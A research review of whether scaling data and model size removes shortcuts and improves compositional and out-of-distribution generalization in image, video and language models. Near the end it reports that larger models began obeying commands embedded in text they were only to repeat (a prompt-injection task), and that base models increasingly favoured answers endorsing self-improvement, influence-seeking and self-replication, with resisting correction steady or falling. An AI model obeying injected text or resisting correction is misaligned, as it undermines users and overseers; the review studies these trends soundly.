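In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to identify two properties at once, such as shape and colour, then tested them on unseen pairs. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other, so every red object might be a square. They quadrupled the number of training images, but accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. We would expect this, because the training data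 contained no counterexample to the rule "red means square".

Adding new pairs worked much better. Accuracy on unseen pairs was no better than chance when training covered less than 10% of the possible pairs, 60% to 80% when it covered between a quarter and three quarters of them, and above 90% on most datasets when it covered more. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

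Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, provide the strongest evidence that joint scaling can work with far less complete coverage. They built artificial tasks from a fixed set of modules, each a table of weights. Each task adds several modules together to make a small network, and the model has to predict that network's outputs. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing six out of 32 gives 906,192. They trained ordinary fully connected networks, with roughly 100,000 to tens of millions of parameters, on some tasks and tested them on the rest, which made up between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks depending on the experiment.

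Performance on unseen tasks improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The number of training tasks needed for good performance also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, large enough networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. This held for six ways of describing the task to the network, including plain language and a few worked examples.

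These results are hard to reconcile with the argument from counting solutions. A larger network has more ways to memorise its training tasks and fail on the rest, yet larger networks did better. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that this is because memorising every combination takes exponentially more capacity as tasks become more complex, while the general solution is much smaller. They prove that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they do not prove that training will find it.

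The results also depend on which tasks appear in training. Every module has to appear, and the modules must not split into groups that never mix. If modules 1 to 8 appeared only with each other, and modules 9 to 16 did the same, different sets of modules could produce identical training data, so no network of any size could identify the correct set from that data. Performance also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

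Theory gives similar grounds for optimism about tasks carried out in steps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that when tasks have T steps with D choices at each, training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D, ignoring logarithmic factors, can be enough to learn all D^T of them. With ten choices and five steps, there are 100,000 tasks in total. In the paper's experiments on parity (telling whether a count is odd or even), Transformers generalised this widely only when they wrote out their intermediate steps.

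A model can do well on unseen combinations by using a shortcut. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Sorting a string and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as doing the reverse, so a model trained on one order can succeed on the other by recognising an overall task it already knows. When the researchers removed all such equivalent sequences, models trained only on final answers scored close to zero.

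This objection doesn't apply directly to Redhardt and colleagues, whose definition requires every combination of modules to produce a different function. Their tasks also add modules together, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' tasks apply operations one after another, which may be harder to learn from final answers alone. Both teams found that coverage matters. In the string tasks, accuracy fell steadily as operations appeared in positions or pairs that were less common in training, even for models trained on the intermediate steps. Transformers with 12 layers instead of three showed similar trends.

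Scaling data without scaling the model has limits. In *-CFQ* (2020), a study of a compositional language task, Transformers' error levelled off at large training sets when model size and training steps were fixed. Extra data still helped with unfamiliar combinations, but these remained difficult at every training set size.

It is unclear how well real datasets meet the conditions under which joint scaling worked. Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage because they designed the modules themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the parts that make up photographs or text. The available evidence suggests that coverage is incomplete. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the noun-adjective combinations they checked never appeared in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. The rare or missing combinations included plausible phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted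 apple". They also tested CLIP and other pretrained image models on unseen pairs of properties. These models did better than networks trained from scratch, but they still improved when the researchers trained the classifier on top of them with more kinds of pair.

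## What happens in image and video models as both grow?

As image models and their datasets have grown, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy has risen a great deal, and the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy has often narrowed. There is less evidence that models have given up particular shortcuts. A model that still uses a shortcut can improve on both measures by becoming better at recognising objects in general. To find out whether it still uses the shortcut, researchers need images in which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers.

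### Moving along the line or above it

Researchers usually plot each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. Most conditions were synthetic changes such as blur and noise, but seven were natural shifts, which use unmodified images such as video frames or newly collected photographs. On most of the natural shifts, models trained in the standard way fell close to a single line, β, which gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

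ρ = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

The points form a straight line only on rescaled axes, such as axes showing the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. In the earlier made-up example, ordinary classifiers fell from 75% to 63% and CLIP from 75% to 69%. The odds for the ordinary classifiers fall from 3:1 to 1.7:1, a factor of 1.76. The table adds a more accurate model whose odds fall by the same factor.

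| Model | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 75% | 63% | 12 | 0 |
| On the line, more accurate | 90% | 84% | 6 | 0 |
| Above the line | 75% | 69% | 6 | 6 |

The more accurate model on the line has half the gap of the 75% model but no effective robustness. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different cues.

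Taori and colleagues found that special training methods rarely lifted models above the line on natural shifts. Larger and more varied training sets did in several cases, but the gains were small and inconsistent. A model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line. Noisy Student, a classifier that used 300 million extra images from a Google collection, was 1.1 points above it, while another model trained on the same collection was 0.2 points below. At best, extra data narrowed the gap on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. CLIP, which was trained on more varied images, surpassed this result a year later.

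*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more than 3,000 models and to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. On remakes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the line explained over 99% of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images from the same source moved it along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new image by comparing it with stored ones, followed the same line as neural networks, so two models at the same point can work in very different ways.

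These results contradict the claim that scaling cannot help at all, since models on the line keep gaining OOD accuracy as they improve in-distribution. But the relationship does not hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the line can slope downwards when training labels are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features. A developer who then chose the model with the best in-distribution score could get one of the worst for new conditions.

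### Texture against shape

The best-known test of a single shortcut uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People have a shape bias of 96%, while most vision models have a shape bias of about 20% to 30%. In 2019, a team led by Geirhos found strong texture bias in networks trained on ImageNet.

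In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 out-of-distribution tests, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and these texture-shape conflicts. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The best models matched or beat the people on most of the tests, but none matched their shape bias.

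Training data had the largest effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a vision transformer, a more powerful design, trained on one million. Design also mattered, since transformers did better than convolutional networks when both trained on one million images. Learning from images without labels made little difference by itself. One such method, SimCLR, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images, but ordinary supervised networks did just as well when they trained on images altered in the same way.

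Shape bias had different causes. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, raised shape bias without a larger model or more original photographs, and stronger adversarial training raised it further. But stronger adversarial training also made networks worse at recognising randomly degraded images, and rotating the images by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. A network can therefore rely less on texture and still do badly in other new conditions.

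Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether models make mistakes on the same images. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance. Error consistency measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two classifiers agreed on 97% of images, κ would be 0.68. Most models, even those with very different designs, were more consistent with each other than with people. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. They found that different networks trained on the same dataset agreed more than identical networks trained on different datasets. Making a network more flexible may therefore leave its shortcuts in place. *Spuriosity Rankings (2022)* provides similar evidence from 89 models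 tested on images ranked by how strongly they showed misleading cues. The classes with the largest accuracy gaps between high- and low-ranked images tended to be the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.69.

Much larger models later came closer to the human figure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. The model was trained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. This result shows that a large model can rely less on texture than early ImageNet networks did, although 13% of the answers counted still matched the texture. The comparison does not isolate a cause, because ViT-22B differs from those networks in data, size and design. The test also does not cover shortcuts based on backgrounds.

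The evidence that size improved out-of-distribution accuracy is clearer. ViT-22B scored substantially higher on ObjectNet than ViT-e, a four-billion-parameter model trained on the same images, even though accuracy on ImageNet had stopped improving. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy on both tests, but more on ImageNet, so effective robustness fell. A developer would probably still prefer the fine-tuned model because it makes fewer mistakes on both.

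In a separate experiment, researchers used ViT models to predict whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling or attractive. The accuracy gap between men and women narrowed as the models grew, but the difference in how often the models assigned each label to men and women did not depend on model size. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* attributes that difference to the training labels, which accurate models reproduce.

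### CLIP on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

Tests built around the shortcuts of ImageNet classifiers may miss shortcuts that a model learns from web data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's mistakes. For each kind of animal, they collected 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, then removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group.

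The final set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Across the whole set, its accuracy was 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones.

Part of this drop comes from how they chose the photographs. The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 3.5 for the model used to select them, compared with 2.7 to 2.8 for three models of the same size and design trained on other data. Taori and colleagues found a stronger effect in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one classifier had got wrong. Among models more accurate than that classifier, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's failures can therefore exaggerate both the original problem and later progress.

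Wang and colleagues allowed for this by leaving the ViT-B/32 design and LAION-400M, the dataset used to train the selection model, out of their scaling comparisons. The table still includes LAION-400M because comparing it with LAION-2B, which comes from a similar source and is about five times as large, shows the effect of adding data. The last column is calculated from the accuracies they report. Models are listed in order of size.

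| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
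| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Model size mattered more than the amount of data. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14 on the same data nearly halved the drop, while using five times as much data at a fixed model size reduced it by less than two points. Filtering the data also helped. The model trained on DataComp-1B had a much smaller drop than the same design trained on the larger LAION-2B.

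When both the model and the dataset grew, the drop fell from 20.9 points for the smallest model on the smaller dataset to 10.6 for the largest model on the larger one. But most of this narrowing goes with higher overall accuracy. If the odds had still been divided by 2.4, the drop for ViT-bigG/14 would have been 13 points, far below the 20 points for ViT-B/16. For OpenAI's original CLIP models, the drop narrowed from 16.5 points with ViT-B/16 to 15.1 with ViT-L/14, but the divisor rose from 2.1 to 2.5. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which they measured against a fitted line rather than a fixed divisor. On either measure, the largest models still did worse on the hard photographs.

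Classifiers trained only on ImageNet had smaller drops than many CLIP models. ViT-B/16, for example, dropped 10.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP has learned shortcuts that matter less to ImageNet models. This is plausible, but the test is built from a CLIP model's mistakes, just as some tests on which CLIP looked more robust are built around ImageNet models. The comparison therefore depends partly on which model's shortcuts the test contains.

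A model with a small drop can also have poor accuracy. MiniGPT-4, an early chatbot that accepts images, lost only 8.3 points but recognised 39.7% of the animals in the hard photographs when choosing from 20 names.

CLIP's training objective does not seem to protect it from shortcuts. Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified model that matching images to captions can teach a network to use the background when the background is prominent and strongly correlated with the caption. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures where each kind of object usually appeared against a particular background colour. Fine-tuning it to match captions gave no clear advantage over ordinary classification when the colours changed, even when the captions mentioned the background colour.

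### Does the background cause the drop?

CLIP models do lose accuracy on CounterAnimal, but later work disputes that backgrounds explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compares CLIP's results with and without a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. If backgrounds caused the whole drop, isolating the animal should have removed it. For some models the drop hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a larger model trained on another filtered dataset.

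*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by hiding parts of each image and measuring how CLIP's answer changes. It attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species. Viewpoint and size could also vary with the background. For example, the small CLIP model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. A vulture in the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, whereas one in a tree is usually perched and may be partly hidden.

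CLIP does use backgrounds to some extent, though. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land in the Waterbirds test. The test shows the same birds against different backgrounds, so pose and size cannot explain the difference. A modified CLIP model trained on 12 million images was less sensitive to backgrounds than the original, which was trained on 400 million. The modified model also had a different design, so this does not show that extra data made the shortcut worse, but training on 400 million images had clearly not removed it.

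More recent tests suggest gradual improvement in CLIP models. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases where parts of a CLIP model responded to the wrong concept, including ambiguous words and text within images. Larger models were better at telling true examples of a class from images that shared only a misleading cue. *SwordBench* (2026) still describes CounterAnimal as evidence that CLIP relies partly on backgrounds. That is reasonable, provided the full drop isn't treated as a measure of that reliance.

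A stricter test is to make the background a perfect guide during training and then reverse it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes such a test with pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal. Each animal appears against only one background while a pretrained model is being adapted to the task, and against the other background in the main test. A model that learned to classify by background would fail badly, even if its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was high. These tests concern CLIP and related models, so they are only indirect evidence about newer chatbots that accept images.

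### Physical laws in generated video

Video models offer another test of whether growth leads to general rules, because a model that had learned a law of motion should apply it correctly at unfamiliar speeds. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models on simple simulated scenes in which a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell under gravity. Given the first three frames, the models generated the rest, and the researchers compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with those in the simulator.

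Researchers increased the training set from 30,000 videos to 3 million, and the model from 22.5 million parameters to 310 million. For constant motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, error fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.427. With 89.5 million parameters, error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better, so there was no sign that scaling data and parameters together would close the gap.

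This is unsurprising, because no training video contradicts the rule that balls move only within a certain range of speeds. The models may also have lacked a strong bias toward the simple law the simulator used.

Scaling worked much better for new combinations of familiar objects. In another simulator, each scene had a red ball and four of eight other object types, giving 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues trained models on some of these combinations and asked people to mark generated videos that looked physically impossible.

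| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

With the same training data, the larger model did better on new combinations. More data also helped, but the number of videos and the number of combinations grew together, so the table does not separate their effects. Kang and colleagues argue that variety matters more than volume. Even the set of six combinations showed every pair of object types interacting, so the new scenes contained no unfamiliar pairs.

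Other experiments show why speeds outside the training range were harder. When the researchers trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, it tended to make medium-speed balls slow down or speed up until they resembled the training videos. Its predictions became much better when the researchers narrowed the missing range or included some medium speeds without increasing the number of videos. In the collision task, errors were small when the missing speeds were surrounded by speeds from training and large when they lay outside. The convex hull of the training data was therefore a useful guide to errors for these two physical quantities, although it predicts errors on ordinary photographs poorly when researchers measure it in pixels.

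More varied data could also mislead the models. In one experiment, every training ball moved fast and from left to right, and the test used slower balls moving the same way. When Kang and colleagues added mirrored copies of the training videos, with balls moving right to left, the model made some slow balls reverse direction after the opening frames, apparently because it was imitating a mirrored video. They call this case-based generalisation, meaning the model follows a similar training example instead of a general rule.

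To find out what counted as similar, they made two attributes conflict. For instance, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it the opening frames of a blue ball. The model turned the ball into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. They also compared other pairs and found that colour had the strongest influence, followed by size, speed and shape. Scimeca and colleagues also found that image classifiers relied more on colour than size and more on size than shape, although with different networks and a different task.

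These results hold for small models trained from scratch on simple scenes, but current commercial video models are far larger and learn from more varied footage. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) notes that Google's Veo 3 can generate a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. This is an improvement in what models can generate, but it is weak evidence that they have learned general laws, because the training footage probably contains many bouncing balls. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also points out that if a prompt says an apple falls, the model may show it falling because of the instruction rather than because it predicted the motion.

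Standard scoring does not distinguish between these explanations either. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives each video one point for each of five physical requirements, such as objects not passing through one another. A model could earn all five points in a familiar scene by imitating similar videos. To repeat Kang and colleagues' test on a commercial model, researchers would need to know which speeds and objects its training data covered, and developers rarely publish those data.

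*World Models*, a survey published in June 2026, concludes that current video models learn regularities that usually agree with physics but do not treat physical laws as fixed constraints. It leaves open whether training on more recorded video can change this, or whether models also need to act on their surroundings and observe the results.

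## What happens in language models as both grow?

Language models do better on most tests as they grow, including many designed to expose shortcuts. But some performance gaps between easy and hard conditions persist or widen, and models of every size learn accidental correlations from fine-tuning data. Most of the evidence doesn't separate the effects of parameters and data, because researchers typically compare models of different sizes or rank models by training computation, which rises with both.

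### Word overlap in pairs of sentences

Language models can take a well-known shortcut in tasks like MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). A hypothesis that reuses the premise's words often follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect this. The test covers three versions of the shortcut, and the table shows how each can fail.

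| The model answers "entails" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A run of consecutive words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete clause within the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

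McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, and concluded that the models' answers were consistent with these shortcuts. *SesameBERT* (2019) notes that BERT did well on MultiNLI but poorly on HANS, and suggests that counterexamples in MultiNLI are too rare to stop a model from learning the shortcut. If so, collecting more sentence pairs in the same way would not change the proportion of counterexamples.

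A larger model may still make better use of the few counterexamples available. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of different sizes on the same MultiNLI data, the larger ones did better on the worst-performing group.

The HANS results are now mainly of historical interest because BERT is tiny by current standards. Today's models can also answer such questions without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, so a high HANS score from one of them would be weak evidence that scale had removed the shortcut. The model might never have trained on the data from which BERT learned the shortcut.

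### Patterns in the prompt

Models can also pick up shortcuts from a prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user gives a model several worked examples before the real question. The examples do not change the model's parameters, but they act like a very small training set, and more than one rule may fit them.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The examples therefore fit both the rule of judging a bet by its expected value and the rule of judging it by its outcome.

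The final question separates the two rules. In one item, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The expected value of the bet is

0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

The bet was a bad one, so the right answer is no, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer yes.

A pattern can mislead a model only once the model can detect it. The table shows an idealised version of how this affects accuracy.

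| What the model can do | Accuracy when the outcome matches the odds | Accuracy when the outcome contradicts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow neither rule | 50% | 50% |
| Judge a bet by its outcome | 100% | 0% |
| Judge a bet by its expected value | 100% | 100% |

Every final question in Hindsight Neglect is of the kind in the last column, so the accuracy of a model that improved in these stages would fall from 50% to 0% and then rise to 100%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would stay at 50% and then rise to 100%, which would hide the shortcut.

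The first two stages fit the results well. The smallest models scored around chance, and accuracy fell below chance when training used about 10^22 operations. This measure combines parameters and data, and their ratio differed between model series. McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic's research models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens. At every model size, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as training continued, so more data made the problem worse even with the number of parameters fixed.

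This problem differs from the one in the solution-counting argument. Larger models did worse because they had become able to follow the simpler rule but not yet the correct one. If this explanation is right, the decline should end once a model can work out the intended task.

Another winning task, Repetitive Algebra, gives nine solved equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a question whose answer is 39. A model that copies the most common answer gets the question right, while a model that copies the most recent answer gets it wrong. If small models did the first and larger ones did the second, accuracy would fall with size even though both used a shortcut, so a decline may not mean that larger models rely more on shortcuts. GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse at this task with size, while Google's PaLM models got better.

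Larger models can also be more sensitive to a prompt's format. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models' performance varied more with the format of a few-shot prompt, even when its content stayed the same.

### Which of these trends reversed

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and found that performance on seven of the 11 winning tasks declined at first but began to recover in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those seven, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The table covers six of the tasks and adds results for GPT-4 where available.

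| Task | What misleads the model | Largest PaLM model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | How the bet turned out | Strong recovery | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | The last answer in the prompt | No decline to reverse | Nearly perfect |
| Sig Figs | Rounding to decimal places instead of significant figures | Strong recovery | No result |
| Into the Unknown | An option that repeats what the prompt has already said | Still declining | Good |
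| NeQA | The answer that would be right without the word "not" | Slight recovery, still below the smallest | No result |
| Memo Trap | The usual ending of a familiar phrase | Slight recovery, still below the smallest | Below chance |

The clearest reversal was on the Hindsight Neglect task, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. The trend across the first four models had pointed to a further decline.

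Memo Trap is the clearest exception. It asks a model to end a well-known phrase with an unusual word, for example to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. The usual ending is nearly always right in ordinary text, so training on more text should make a model more likely to predict it. McKenzie and colleagues find it harder to predict whether such trends will reverse than whether trends caused by misleading examples in a prompt will.

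Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalise a sentence containing a command, without obeying it. Performance improved until about 10^21 operations, because models learned to follow the examples, and then declined as they began to obey the command.

These reversals are only partly evidence about scale. McKenzie and colleagues had few details about GPT-4 and were unsure whether it belonged to the same series as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues found that giving models one worked example, or having them reason step by step before answering, turned several declines into improvements. Current models routinely reason this way, so their scores would reflect more than parameters and data. The contest also published its datasets, and later models may have trained on them.

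McKenzie and colleagues cite a study that tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on Python code, on prompts with and without subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote correct code more often in both cases, but the gap between the two grew with size. Whether scaling removes a weakness can therefore depend on whether we measure the errors in each condition or the difference between conditions.

### Gaps between kinds of text

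*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such gaps change when parameters and data grow together. The researchers trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. At each compute level, they tried several combinations of model size and training tokens and fitted their scaling laws to the best ones. Model size and training tokens both increase along the resulting curve, so it shows the effect of scaling them together.

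They assume that error on each kind of text falls as a power of computation, F. The ratio between the error on one kind of text and the error on a baseline is then also a power of F:

error on the group / error on the baseline = γ × F^Δ

Here γ sets the initial disparity, and Δ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the group's. The gap narrows when Δ is negative, because the group is improving faster, and widens when Δ is positive, even if both errors are falling.

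The gaps narrowed on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, a mixture of web pages and synthetic text, loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as computation rose a hundredfold, while loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss dropped from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes Δ about −0.05. The gaps also tended to narrow with the other two datasets, although with DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, the humanities gap fell only from 21% to 12%.

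Results were less uniform for regional varieties of English. Held and colleagues measured loss on written texts from ten national collections, each designed to sample the same kinds of writing. Loss fell for every variety. The table shows how performance on four of them changed relative to US English, with ranges covering the three training datasets.

| Variety of English | Relative change per tenfold increase in computation | Gap with US English |
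|---|---|---|
| Canada | +0.3% to +0.5% | Narrowed |
| Singapore | 0% to +0.1% | Stayed about the same |
| Nigeria | −0.3% to −0.8% | Widened |
| Sri Lanka | −0.5% to −0.9% | Widened |

With one of the datasets, the smallest models did about equally well on Nigerian and Singaporean English. At 10^20 operations, models did about 2% worse on Singaporean English than on US English, and about 5% worse on Nigerian English. A test at a single size would have missed this change.

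The likely reason is that the training data contain different amounts of text in each variety. Held and colleagues had no direct count, so they used estimates of how many English speakers were online in each country when the data were collected. These estimates correlated with the rate of relative improvement at 0.82 to 0.84. The same problem arose with rare visual concepts, where collecting more data in the same proportions did not close the gaps.

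Held and colleagues also varied parameters and data separately to find out which mattered. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of tokens fixed changed the gaps in much the same way as scaling both together. When they gave a model with 40 million parameters more tokens, all the varieties improved in parallel and the gaps hardly changed. Model size therefore seems to have caused both the narrowing and the widening, although the test of data alone used only one very small model.

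Larger models were better at every variety, including Nigerian English, so the widening gaps don't support the claim that extra parameters do more harm than extra data can undo. The gaps widened because the models improved more on the varieties that were probably more common in training. A higher loss on Nigerian English is also not by itself evidence of a shortcut, because a model may just know fewer of the names and expressions in those texts.

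In a third comparison, Held and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to answers that expressed risky attitudes, using questions written by an Anthropic model. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with scale. Answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction stayed about as likely or became less so. In models trained on Nemotron-CC, the probability of answers in favour of resisting correction fell by 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. These are base models completing multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a finished assistant would act.

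All of these models are small. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest runs here. The fitted trends may continue to that scale, but the reversals in Hindsight Neglect are a reason for caution.

### Correlations in fine-tuning data

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example conversations. They usually combine many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental differences between these datasets.

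Researchers studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developer, Ai2, released all of its post-training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding problems. The trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. It uses formal vocabulary as a shortcut for detecting requests for code.

Ai2 made Tülu 3 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, using the same fine-tuning data and similar methods for all three. This allowed Murray and colleagues to vary the number of parameters with the fine-tuning data held fixed. They tested three accidental correlations from the data:

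- Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to unusually short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without any introduction.
- A maths problem with a backstory about a character led to a particular solution format.

For each correlation, researchers added the cue to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared. All three models had learned all three correlations to a significant degree. The smallest model followed them most consistently, but there was otherwise no clear trend with size, and a model about 50 times as large still used them.

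This result does not show that joint scaling fails, because the fine-tuning data did not grow. But more data of the same kind might not have helped. One set of maths problems in the Tülu 3 data pairs a two-part question with the closing phrase "I hope it is correct" 93% of the time, across more than 100,000 examples. A larger sample from the same source would repeat that correlation.

Some of these correlations also reduce accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Most answers in that dataset also use a Python package called SymPy, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX commands to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often. It made up the results of these calculations, and its accuracy fell.

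In another test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. The model's answers became 70% shorter, often a single word without any working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size with different training data, hardly changed, which suggests the style itself did not make the questions harder.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models of the same size, either with fewer of these rejections or with a small number of well-chosen examples that accept true claims. Either change made the models reject fewer true claims, while they still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

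Later stages of post-training strengthened some of the correlations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. For Tülu 3, these stages were preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

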